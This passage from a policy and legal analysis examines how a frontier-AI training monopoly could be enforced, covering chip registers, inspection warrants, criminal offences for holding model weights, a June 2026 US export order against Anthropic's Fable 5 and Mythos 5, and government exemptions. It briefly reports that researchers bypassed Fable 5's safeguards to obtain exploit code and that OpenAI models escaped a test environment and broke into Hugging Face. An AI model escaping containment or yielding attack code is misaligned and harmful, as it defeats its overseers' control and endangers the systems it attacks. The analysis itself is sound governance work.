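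Those reports came under Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. The order also covered computing clusters above 10^20 operations per second, a threshold 1,000 times higher than ControlAI's. A cluster of 50,000 H100s would have fallen below that threshold, although it could in theory perform 10^25 FLOP in less than two and a half days. The order separately required developers to report very large training runs and cloud companies to identify foreign customers. The order showed that a government could set up such reporting, but nobody tested whether it would catch a company that lied.

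In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued an interim rule limiting remote access to advanced AI chips from certain countries, according to Political Wire's *U.S. Moves to Limit Remote Access to Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Two members of the House introduced the Cloud Security Act in June. It would let cloud providers report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries (IANS, *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole*, 2026). Reporting would be voluntary, so a provider could stay silent to keep a profitable customer.

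The Chip Security Act would require a way to detect whether smugglers had diverted exported AI chips. The version that a House committee passed in March, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would give the Commerce Department a year to impose the requirement and let it choose between methods such as location signals and periodic audits. Rehman objects that owners can prepare for periodic audits, so inspectors should arrive at random or with very little notice.

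The chip industry's trade association called the tracking rules potentially infeasible. But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him they could track the chips, though he has nothing from them in writing, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

In mid-November Congress was considering whether to add the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill. Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (2026) reports that the House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill by October. Rehman expected the final text in December. Another bill on chip exports, the *AI OVERWATCH Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), went to the Senate banking committee in April. The Chip Security Act would not help an authority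 find an American company training AI on American soil, where most of the world's AI computing power is.

Senator Sanders introduced S. 4214, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, in the U.S. Senate in March 2026, and it went to the commerce committee. The bill would halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centres in the United States until Congress passed further AI laws. It would also require the Secretary of Energy to publish quarterly reports on every AI data centre. The Secretary could issue subpoenas, demand written answers, inspect sites and withhold future permits from owners who did not comply.

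The reports would cover energy, water, noise, wages and finances, but not the number of chips or what they were used for. An authority could compare the energy figures with a chip register, if it had one. The bill applies to any site used for AI "at scale", a term it does not define, and to sites above 20 megawatts with certain kinds of power supply or cooling. Twenty megawatts would power about 28,600 H100s, ignoring cooling and other equipment. A third as many chips could reach 10^25 FLOP within two weeks, so a training law would need a much lower threshold, preferably one based on the number of chips.

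### When inspectors need a warrant

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, including searches of business premises. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), an Idaho electrical and plumbing company turned away a federal safety inspector who had no warrant, and the Supreme Court ruled for the company. But the Court made the warrant fairly easy to get. For a routine inspection, officials don't need evidence of a violation if they can show a judge that they selected the site under a neutral plan, such as random choice from a register.

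The US Supreme Court has allowed inspections without a warrant in a few closely regulated industries, including liquor, firearms, mining and vehicle dismantling. Under *New York v. Burger* (1987), the government must have a substantial interest and need to inspect without a warrant, and the statute must limit when, where and what officials inspect. In *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court declined to add hotels and noted that it had recognised only four such industries in 45 years.

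Data centres have no long history of close regulation. But in *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), the mining case, the Court reasoned that a new and dangerous industry such as nuclear power could qualify for warrantless inspection without such a history. MIRI notes that American nuclear plants have resident federal inspectors. Large AI clusters under a strict licensing law would have a reasonable chance of qualifying too, though Congress would be wise to include a warrant procedure in case the courts disagreed. S. 4214 has no such procedure, so a court would probably require a warrant whenever an owner refused entry.

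The US Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 offers a model for inspecting data centres. Officials must first ask for the owner's consent, which the owner can refuse without giving a reason. If the owner refuses a routine inspection, officials must apply for an administrative warrant and explain why they chose the plant and what they want to examine. If the owner refuses a challenge inspection, which another country has demanded because it suspects a violation, officials need a criminal search warrant based on probable cause.

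If Congress copied these rules for AI, the most urgent inspections would require the most evidence. MIRI's draft would allow a challenge inspection based on "credible information", but a foreign intelligence service might have that information and refuse to show it to an American judge. The 24-hour deadline is less of a problem because judges can issue warrants within hours. An AI law could let officials get an administrative warrant when they found an objective mismatch, such as a building using far more power than its registered chips required.

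The US government can usually get a company's records more easily than it can enter the company's premises. It can issue a subpoena, which the company may contest before a judge. In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the Supreme Court upheld federal rules that made banks keep customer records and report large domestic transactions. The ruling is probably the closest precedent for requiring cloud providers to identify their customers and report how much computation each customer uses.

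Inspectors may also see a developer's code, data and training methods. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for US federal employees to disclose confidential business information without legal authority, but it was not written for foreign inspectors. The chemical weapons act extends its confidentiality rules to the OPCW's staff and lets companies sue the US government for wrongs by members of an inspection team.

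An AI monopoly would add a conflict of interest, because the consortium could benefit from any secrets that inspectors passed on. The law should forbid inspectors from sharing secrets with the consortium, and perhaps from working there for several years after they stop inspecting. Inspectors should prefer methods that don't expose code, such as counting chips and limiting connections.

### What cheaper training does to the scheme

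MIRI relies on a 2024 estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year, and progress may well be faster now. At that rate, a model that takes about 117 days to train on 1,000 H100s today could be trained in the same time on only 37 H100s three years from now. MIRI judges that an authority might find the 1,000-chip cluster but would have great difficulty finding the 37-chip one.

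To give the same protection, the register's threshold would have to fall from 16 H100s to about five after one year, two after two years and less than one after three. ControlAI's threshold would fall to a single chip in a little over four years. An H100 cost about $31,000 in 2025, so the register would soon cover small businesses and wealthy hobbyists. MIRI does not want governments to monitor consumer computers, which is one reason it would also restrict research into better algorithms.

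Whether the register's threshold must fall as algorithms improve depends on the purpose of the monopoly. If governments mainly want the consortium to stay ahead, the threshold can stay where it is, because the consortium can use the same algorithms on far more chips. If they want to prevent anyone else from gaining a particular dangerous ability, the threshold has to keep falling, and within a few years the authority would be looking for clusters so small that it had little hope of finding them.

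Starting a sales register early would help. AI chips typically stay in use for only a few years, so a register that began in 2027 would cover most working chips by the early 2030s. By then, though, a few hundred unregistered H100s might be enough for a training run that needs tens of thousands today.

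## Offences for possessing, hosting or sharing model weights

A chip register can help an authority catch people who train a frontier model illegally, but not people who get the weights from somebody else. A hacker or an employee might steal them from the consortium, or a company outside the treaty might sell them. Developers have already published the weights of many capable models, and a ban on training would not remove those copies.

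Copying a model is quick, and running the copy takes little equipment. At four bits per weight, a model with one trillion weights is a 500-gigabyte file, which takes 67 minutes to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. A standard server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of fast memory, enough to run it. The MIRI draft treaty would not require a cluster that small to be registered.

Existing law already covers some possession of stolen weights. Under 18 U.S.C. 1832, an American who knowingly possesses a stolen trade secret can go to prison for up to ten years if they intend someone other than the owner to profit and know that the owner will be harmed. But weights that anyone can download are hardly secret, and the statute does not stop a company that trains an illegal model from sharing the weights, because the company owns the secret.

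### The closest precedents

The United States briefly had a rule on exporting weights. In January 2025 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which required a licence to export the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Companies based in the United States and 18 allied countries could use an exception. Wilful breaches of American export controls carry up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine.

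The rule did not cover published weights, or unpublished models less capable than the best published one. An American who simply kept a copy at home needed no licence. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* recounts that the bureau rescinded the rule in May 2025, just before companies had to comply with most of it.

British lawmakers have gone further, but for a much narrower class of models. The Crime and Policing Bill, which the government introduced in February 2025, makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply an AI tool for generating child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. The offence covers tools made or adapted for that use, so an ordinary image generator does not become illegal because a user could misuse it. A frontier model has many lawful uses, so a law against possessing one could not rely on its purpose in the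 same way.

Britain's older offence of possessing indecent images of children, in section 160 of the Criminal Justice Act 1988, has defences that would better suit an offence of possessing weights. The accused can show that they had a legitimate reason for having the image, that they had not seen it and had no cause to suspect it was indecent, or that it arrived unrequested and they did not keep it for an unreasonable time.

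The harshest American bill against Chinese models is Senator Hawley's S. 321, the *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025). It would ban the import of any AI technology or intellectual property developed in China, starting 180 days after enactment. Anyone who wilfully broke the ban would face the criminal penalties that apply to export control violations. The civil penalty requires no particular state of mind, so a company that unknowingly downloaded a Chinese model could still have to pay. The bill doesn't ban possession, so a company that downloaded a model before the ban took effect could apparently keep it.

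S. 321 was still in committee in July 2026, according to PolicySoup's *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025*. As introduced, the narrower No Adversarial AI Act would stop federal agencies from buying or deploying AI from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, according to The Star's *China-tied AI tools like DeepSeek face US federal ban over ‘threat’* (2025).

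None of these measures makes it a crime to possess a general-purpose model. In July 2026 the Trump administration revived the idea of banning Chinese models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*, but Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found no blanket ban by mid-October. A month later officials were considering a much milder rule that would make companies such as Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen model for customer service, disclose their use of Chinese models on their websites, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026).

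### The order against Anthropic in June 2026

The US government has used export controls to shut down a hosted model, one that users reach over the internet while its weights stay on the developer's servers. On June 9, 2026, the American developer Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity.

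On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick informed Anthropic by letter that it would need a licence before exporting or transferring either of two models to any destination worldwide, or to any "foreign person" wherever located, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported that Lutnick feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models.

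The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from all users, including Americans.

Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to demonstrate an exploit. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, called the result a working cyber weapon and accused Anthropic of refusing to fix or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the vulnerabilities were minor and that other public models could find them. It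 accepted that government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a fair and transparent process set out in statute.

The legal basis was also doubtful. American export rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export". But someone who queries Fable never receives its weights or source code. Harvard Law Review notes that the Bureau of Industry and Security said in 2016 that potential access alone is not a release. The government's best reply was probably that a rival could use distillation, which means collecting a model's answers in bulk and training another model on them. According to the essay, this argument is unlikely to succeed, because giving a foreigner a finished program is not a deemed export under the same rules, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct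 the source code from it.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers model weights the best fit for export control. But a control on weights alone would have affected Anthropic's foreign researchers and not its customers. The US House of Representatives evidently saw a gap too, since it had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access.

On June 18, four members of Congress from both parties asked Lutnick for the factual and legal grounds, and whether unrestricted open-weight models had the same ability (*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). A legal technology company sued on June 23. Three days later, Lutnick allowed listed organisations and their foreign employees to use Mythos 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*.

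Lutnick withdrew the controls entirely on June 30, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. DW reported that it had also promised to look for security risks proactively and cooperate with the government. Fable 5 returned to the public on July 1. Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

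A government can cut off everyone's access to a hosted model in an evening, even on a contested legal theory, but it may be unable to cut off only the people it is worried about. The country hosting a consortium's servers could therefore cut off the other members. If that country also applied export controls to model weights, the consortium would need a licence for every foreign researcher who handled them, unless the implementing law exempted the consortium's staff.

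The case provides very little evidence about copied files, because Commerce could write to one company and that company could switch the model off. Anthropic reports that every model it tested could reproduce the exploit demonstration, including Kimi K2.7 from Moonshot AI, a Chinese company that generally publishes its models' weights. A letter to Moonshot could not have deleted the copies of Kimi on other people's computers.

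### China's draft controls

China's draft export controls of October 2026 take nearly the opposite approach to the June order. They would restrict deploying certain Chinese models overseas, but not foreigners' access through websites, apps or programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt, and later open-source exports would get simplified licensing. Until the final list takes effect, exporters must register the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

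By exempting public files, the government admits that an export control on them would achieve nothing. The American rule of 2025 also exempted them. Both governments would control a model's first release but not the people who already have it, so neither offers a precedent for prosecuting someone who downloads an illegal model from a public site.

### Four acts and what the accused must know

A statute could cover unauthorised weights, meaning weights that somebody produced by illegal reserved training or copied from the consortium without permission. People might possess, host, distribute or modify them, and it would be a mistake to punish all four alike. A workable set of offences might be:

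| Act | What it covers | What the accused must know or intend | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possessing | Keeping a copy under one's own control | Knows that it is an unauthorised model | 2 years |
| Hosting | Storing or running a copy for other people | Knows, usually from an official notice, and fails to remove it | Fine based on revenue, 5 years for managers who deliberately keep it online |
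| Distributing | Sending, selling or publishing a copy | Knows, or is aware of a serious risk | 10 years |
| Modifying | Changing the weights | Knows, and intends to disguise the model, remove its safeguards or make it more capable | 10 years |

Distribution deserves the longest sentence because nobody can reliably undo it. It also justifies a lower mental requirement for conviction, since a person who suspects that a file is a stolen frontier model can choose not to send it. Suspicion should not be enough to convict someone of possession. In a joint report on Chinese models in American business, published in November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party warned that a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. Many later users would not know which model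 they were running.

The modification offence needs an intent requirement because people routinely alter weights for harmless reasons. Compressing a model from 16 bits per weight to four changes almost every number in the file, but people usually do this to fit the model on a smaller machine. Someone who knowingly compresses an unauthorised model would still be guilty of possession.

Even an expert cannot determine a model's training history from its file. Two models with 400 billion weights each have files of the same size, even if one was trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and the other with 1.2 × 10^25, on either side of a 10^25 limit. The authority should therefore publish a list of unauthorised models and ways to recognise them. Prosecutors could still charge someone over an unlisted model, but they would need evidence such as messages with whoever stole it.

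Possession should also end when the owner deletes the file. In *R v Porter* (2006), the English Court of Appeal held that a man did not possess deleted images if he could no longer retrieve them. The same rule would protect an engineer who deleted a model but left irretrievable traces of it on a disk.

### A renamed copy in a public repository

Suppose a company runs a repository with two million models, and a user uploads a 500-gigabyte file labelled as a shipping-logistics model. The file is a copy of an unauthorised frontier model that the authority listed a month earlier.

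The repository checks each upload's hash, a short code computed from the file's contents, against the official list. But the user has changed a few weights, so the file has a completely different hash and the check finds no match. The user has committed the distribution offence and, because the changes were meant as a disguise, the modification offence. The repository has committed no offence. It knows in general that some uploads may be illegal, but an offence should require awareness of a risk with this particular file.

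On Thursday a researcher notices that the shipping model gives the same unusual answers as the listed one. The authority compares the two models' weights, which still match closely despite a few small changes, and sends the repository a notice at noon on Friday. With a 24-hour deadline, the company must block downloads by noon on Saturday. It must also look for versions that other users have made from the file. Deleting every copy would destroy evidence, but keeping one would mean knowingly possessing the model, so the statute should let the company hold a sealed copy for the authority.

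By then 300 accounts have downloaded the file. The repository gives the authority their details, and the authority writes to each account holder. Anyone who deletes the file within, say, a week has a defence. If 270 confirm deleting it, the authority still can't check whether they kept a second copy. It also has to trace the other 30, some of whom are abroad.

A repository that ignored the authority's notice about model weights would be guilty of the hosting offence. Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act, which protects websites from most lawsuits over what users post, does not block federal criminal prosecutions. Failing to check file hashes, or to answer the authority's messages, is better suited to a civil fine. A file shared directly between users' computers has no central host to notify, so the authority would have to identify the people sharing it.

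### Arguments for and against the offences

The main argument for weight offences is that a training ban would achieve little if people could openly use any model that escaped it. According to the House committees, an American developer found in September 2026 that the newest open model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattack tools by itself. It was about as good at this as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Anyone can strip the safeguards from such a model with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. An escaped consortium model would probably be even more capable.

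A possession offence would let police seize an illegal model they found on a private server. Without one, they might have no grounds to do so once the model was public. The offence would also lead banks, insurers and cloud companies to refuse to deal with known users of the model, and a thief would find fewer buyers.

Researchers have good reasons to object to such offences, because some work requires the weights themselves. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial frontier models, but their safeguards blocked the work. The company then ran the Chinese open model GLM 5.2 on its own hardware and went through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. A law could license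 security teams and universities to hold dangerous weights, but they would need the licences in advance, because a company under attack can't wait for a permit.

Badly drafted offences would do much more damage. Gupta and Reddie (2025), in *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation*, object that the definition of AI in S. 321 covers practically all software. The bill's import ban could also affect PyTorch and NumPy, which are standard programming tools, because engineers at Chinese organisations have contributed to them. Offences limited to listed models would avoid both problems. A separate question is whether weights are protected speech. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think they probably are not.

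Enforcement is the harder problem. The House committees spent seven months investigating American companies' use of Chinese models and requested documents from Airbnb, DoorDash and the coding company Anysphere. Although these companies were not breaking the law, the committees concluded that much of the use is hard to track. Gupta and Reddie describe the federal teams that would enforce S. 321 as "threadbare".

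The offences would work best against businesses. A company serving an illegal model to millions of people needs large clusters, suppliers and employees, any of which could expose it. A person with one server could probably use a stolen model for years without anyone finding out. Governments should therefore not rely on a possession offence to contain a leak, and should spend most of the money on preventing leaks.

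### Models released before a ban

A possession offence would be hardest to justify for people who downloaded a model when doing so was legal. MIRI's draft agreement, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would limit training to 10^24 FLOP. By MIRI's estimates, two models whose weights are already public exceed that limit, with DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10^24. MIRI concedes that governments cannot feasibly prevent people from using weights that are already public, and its draft would allow that use to continue.

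Other laws have made people give up property they had owned lawfully. After Britain banned most handguns in 1997, owners handed in about 160,000 and received compensation. A similar amnesty for old models would achieve less, because owners could hand in one copy and keep another. It would mostly remove models from people who obey the law.

The law should exempt every model that was public before a set date. File dates are easy to forge, so the authority should record the hashes of all such models by that date. A holder could then show that an unaltered copy was exempt, and the authority could compare altered copies with the originals.

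But developers who expect a ban would have a reason to publish first. In mid-July 2026, Moonshot announced its Kimi K3 model and promised to release the weights on July 27. Few legislatures can pass a criminal statute in about two weeks. Legislatures could set the cut-off at the day the government announces the bill. Publishing a model between that day and the law's commencement would not be a crime, but continuing to host or distribute it once the law is in force would be.

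## Exemptions for governments and armed forces

Police can seize a stolen model from a private server, but they are unlikely to raid their own country's defence ministry, even if it is training a frontier model in secret. A ban on reserved training would therefore do little to reassure other countries unless it also bound the government that passed it.

### Whom the existing instruments bind

The Chemical Weapons Convention binds states themselves. Its members promise "never under any circumstances" to make or use chemical weapons, which rules out an exception for wartime. Under *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the MIRI draft treaty, each government would likewise promise not to conduct training runs above the limits and, separately, not to permit anyone in its jurisdiction to conduct them.

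Resolution 1540 covers only people who act without a state's authority. Other instruments, such as the European Union's AI Act and the Council of Europe's AI convention, regulate a technology but exclude defence or national security. An AI monopoly that followed either pattern would restrict private business but leave every army free to train its own frontier model.

A state can also accept limits under a treaty without applying them to itself in domestic law. If a country ratified the MIRI draft treaty but passed a criminal law that covered only companies, air force officers who trained a model above the limit would commit no crime, and a local judge might have no power to stop them.

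### Whether "person or entity" includes the government

Sanders and Casar promise that "no person or entity" may develop or deploy superintelligence. American courts might read that phrase as excluding the Pentagon, even though it seems to include everyone.

In the leading recent U.S. Supreme Court case, *Return Mail, Inc. v. United States Postal Service* (2019), a company accused the Postal Service of copying its patented method of processing undeliverable mail. The Postal Service asked a Patent Office board to cancel the patent under a 2011 law that lets a "person" bring such a challenge. Six of the nine justices held that the Postal Service could not use this law, because courts presume that "person" does not include the federal government. A general definition of "person" that Congress has applied to federal statutes since 1947 lists individuals, companies, partnerships and similar bodies,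 but not the government. Courts will set the presumption aside "only upon some affirmative showing of statutory intent to the contrary".

The Postal Service was seeking a benefit, but the Court noted that the presumption applies with particular force when someone argues that a statute makes the government newly liable, as a ban on AI training would.

Supporters of the Sanders and Casar ban could reply that "entity" must add something to "person", but *Return Mail* gives them little help. In a footnote, the U.S. Supreme Court listed "persons or entities", a phrase from a definition of research agreements, among the uses in patent law that plainly exclude the government. The footnote concerned a different statute and would not settle the question. Supporters would also struggle to argue that a ban on dangerous AI makes no sense if the army can build it, because the majority held that serving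 a law's broad purpose is not enough. Justice Breyer, who would have given weight to a law's purpose, dissented.

The proposed penalties also suggest a law aimed at private offenders, since a court cannot dissolve or imprison the Air Force. Individual officers are plainly persons, but they would argue that they were acting for the government under lawful orders. Unless the statute defines its terms more broadly, a judge could reasonably conclude that it does not apply to federal agencies.

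### What an express clause would have to say

The same opinion contains better wording from a patent provision, which referred to "any person, including any governmental or nongovernmental entity". The Court accepted that this included the federal government. An AI law could use that phrase or copy the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which defined "person" to include federal agencies.

A definition would not be enough, because somebody must also be able to enforce the ban. The United States cannot be sued without its consent, as the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States Postal Service v. Konan* (2026) restated in February, and Congress has to give that consent unequivocally. Federal prosecutors answer to the President, who may have ordered the training and can pardon the people who did it. A workable clause might therefore read:

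1. In this Act, "person" includes every department, agency and other entity of the United States, including the armed forces and intelligence agencies, and anyone working for them under contract.
2. No agency may carry out reserved training, pay for it or supply chips for it without the consortium's written authorisation.
3. An official who orders such training, or knowingly takes part in it, commits the offence in this Act. A superior's order is not a defence.
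4. The United States consents to suits in federal court for an order to stop such training. The court may examine secret evidence in private.

The reference to payment in clause 2 gives Congress some extra leverage. Under the Antideficiency Act, an official who knowingly spends money that Congress has not made available can go to prison for up to two years, though no one is known to have been prosecuted for it. Clause 4 should also name who may sue. Lawsuits by ordinary citizens would probably fail, because American courts require claimants to show that the government's conduct has harmed them personally.

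Britain's Chemical Weapons Act 1996 offers a simpler solution. The act binds the Crown, meaning the state, but does not make it criminally liable. The High Court can declare the Crown's conduct unlawful, and civil servants and soldiers are liable like anyone else. This avoids fining a ministry, which would pay with taxpayers' money, but the people who gave the orders still risk prison.

### Exceptions in American chemical and nuclear law

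The American chemical weapons statute has a narrow exemption for the government. The U.S. Code's *Prohibited activities* section allows federal agencies to keep, own, transfer or receive chemical weapons "pending destruction". The government needed this because it had nearly 28,000 tonnes of chemical agents to destroy, which took until 2023. The exemption does not mention developing, producing or using the weapons.

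This exemption is fairly good evidence that the ban covers federal agencies, because Congress would have had no reason to write it if it thought the ban left them out. An AI law could similarly let the government hold weights it had seized from an illegal developer until it deleted them, but not train them further.

The statute gives the government much more freedom on inspections. Under the U.S. Code's *National security exception* (2019), the President may refuse a request to inspect any facility in the United States after determining that the inspection "may pose a threat" to national security interests. This power covers private plants as well as military bases. The President can also reject an individual inspector as a risk to the country's "economic well-being", and the U.S. Code bars all courts from reviewing that objection. The Convention gives its members no general right to refuse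 inspections on security grounds, so a President who refused one on those grounds would probably put the United States in breach.

The United States openly negotiated a national security exemption from nuclear inspections. As a recognised nuclear-weapon state, it did not have to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), but it agreed to some voluntarily. Its Additional Protocol with the agency, in force since 2009, gives inspectors wider access but excludes "activities with direct national security significance to the United States", along with related places and information. The United States decides what qualifies, and it does not breach the protocol by using the exclusion, because the IAEA accepted this wording.

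Other countries could tolerate the exclusion because they already knew that the United States had nuclear weapons, and nobody expected the inspections to prove otherwise. Inspectors under an AI monopoly would have to establish that no member's armed forces were training a frontier model, and an exclusion for national security would exempt the sites that other members most wanted to check. An exception like the chemical one would be worse, since a President could apply it to any company's data centre.

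### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and was one of the three governments that kept its official texts. The Convention banned member states from developing or producing biological weapons and required them to prohibit and prevent such work on their territory. Within about two years of signing, the Soviet government had created Biopreparat, nominally a civilian pharmaceutical organisation, to help develop and produce weapons from anthrax, plague and other diseases. The programme employed tens of thousands of people at its height.

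In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed tainted meat, and the KGB confiscated hospital records. Western governments learned the full scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of an institute in its Biopreparat network, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992, twenty years after the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention.

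The Soviet authorities who should have enforced the ban on biological weapons helped to hide the breach. A member of an AI monopoly could do the same even if its criminal law was good, so other members could not rely on its police to restrain its government. The Soviet case is weaker evidence about international inspections, because the Biological Weapons Convention had none. It also does not show how often governments cheat. The United States ended its own biological weapons programme in 1969 and appears to have kept its promise.

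A secret AI project would need far fewer people than Biopreparat did, though its chips would be harder to hide than its staff. MIRI cites David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI laboratory, who estimated that he would trust fewer than 150 people to develop a frontier model with a huge computing budget.

MIRI concedes that foreign intelligence services may not be able to see what happens inside military facilities, and its plan relies partly on defectors. Its proposal to offer them asylum has precedents. A 1949 law lets the United States admit up to 100 defectors a year, with their families, and a 1992 law offered up to 750 visas to former Soviet weapons scientists and other specialists.

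### The case for an exemption

Governments have legitimate secrets to protect. MIRI acknowledges that intelligence agencies and armed forces may own more computing power than 16 H100s for work unrelated to AI. They would not want foreign inspectors to learn what that work is. Their training data may also reveal informants or weaknesses in their weapons.

Governments would also want a defence against countries that broke the rules. If a hostile state secretly trained a frontier model and used it for cyberattacks, the countries it attacked would want a comparable model. The consortium could supply defensive tools, but a member might fear losing access to them, as Anthropic's customers did in June 2026.

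Political resistance is probably a larger obstacle than either of these. President Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", Roll Call reported. A leader who believes this is unlikely to give up the military's right to build it. According to Casar, some people in the technology industry already oppose a compulsory domestic pause without an international agreement, and generals could take the same position.

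Military operations are a weaker reason for a broad exemption, because a ban on training does not stop an army from running a finished model. The ban would cover adapting one of the consortium's models, however, because the model offence counts earlier training towards the limit and those models would already exceed it. An army that fine-tuned one of them on its own maps and manuals would therefore be carrying out reserved training.

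The law could solve this by letting armed forces use up to 10^23 FLOP to adapt the consortium's models. That is MIRI's limit for modifying older models and 1% of a 10^25 limit. At 40% of their theoretical speed, 128 H100s could do that much computation in about 23 days. The consortium would have to approve each adaptation, since even modest training can remove a model's safeguards.

### The case against an exemption

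A broad exemption would destroy the trust a monopoly needs. If American law let the armed forces train frontier models in secret, China's government would assume they were doing it and start its own project. The United States would reason the same way about China. Private companies would have given up frontier training, but the two governments would still be racing each other, with less public scrutiny than the companies had.

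An exemption for governments and armed forces would be easiest to exploit through contractors. In July 2025 the US Defense Department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Under the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, the chemical weapons exemption covers anyone with proper authority to hold a weapon, which can include a company with permission from the right officer. If an AI law had an equivalent clause, one officer's signature could legalise a private training run, and the company might then sell the model to the public.

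A law could require the government to own the resulting weights and could ban any commercial use of them. The company's engineers would still learn how to build a frontier model, and could use that knowledge as soon as the ban ended or they moved abroad.

On balance, the reasons for an exemption justify protecting secrets and allowing limited adaptation, but not letting armies train frontier models of their own.

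### Inspecting secret sites

Managed access lets inspectors enter a sensitive site while the host controls what they see. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's rules for challenge inspections, the host may remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may also ask the inspectors to choose a set number of buildings at random instead of visiting them all. If the host withholds full access, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' concerns some other way. These rules have had little testing because no member requested a challenge inspection in the Convention's first 28 years.

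Drafters of an AI treaty could not copy the list unchanged. Logging off the computers at a chemical plant protects secrets without hiding the chemicals, but at a data centre it would hide the activity the inspectors had come to check, so they would have to concentrate on the hardware.

Suppose an army declares a data centre with 4,096 H100s in 32 groups of 128, which it uses for code-breaking. It has promised to keep the connections between groups too slow for training a large model. The army covers the screens, and inspectors examine the cables of eight groups chosen at random. If the army has secretly connected half of the groups for training, the inspectors have about a one in 800 chance of missing all of them. If it has connected just four groups, the chance is about 30%, but those 512 chips would need about 19 months to reach 10^25 FLOP at 40% of their theoretical speed.

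The inspectors would have to seal the connections or install cameras, because the army could otherwise change the cables after an inspection. They would also need to return at unpredictable times.

MIRI would allow more automated monitoring and less physical access for foreigners at sensitive sites, though it admits that other members might think this unfair. Both the inspected country and the country requesting a challenge inspection would have to approve the inspectors. During the 24 hours before the site had to admit them, officials from another member could search people and vehicles leaving the site. Monitoring from outside the fence would be less intrusive, but power and network measurements alone would give only clues.

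### Inspectors general and legislatures

Domestic watchdogs can investigate a secret programme more deeply than foreign ones can. In the United States, inspectors general investigate the departments they work in and report to Congress. But the Secretary of Defense can stop an investigation by the department's inspector general on national security grounds, and the inspector general must then inform Congress within 30 days. President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025, including the Defense Department's. A federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate them. An inspector general for an AI ban should work outside the department being investigated and be able to alert Congress without anyone's permission.

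The *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* shows how Congress could supervise military AI directly. U.S. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced the bill in June, and it is with the Senate Armed Services Committee. It avoids the problem in *Return Mail* by naming the Defense Department, as in its rule that "the Department may not" use AI to select targets for nuclear weapons or to launch them. An earlier bill, the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023, relied instead on Congress's control of spending and would have denied federal money for launches without meaningful human control.

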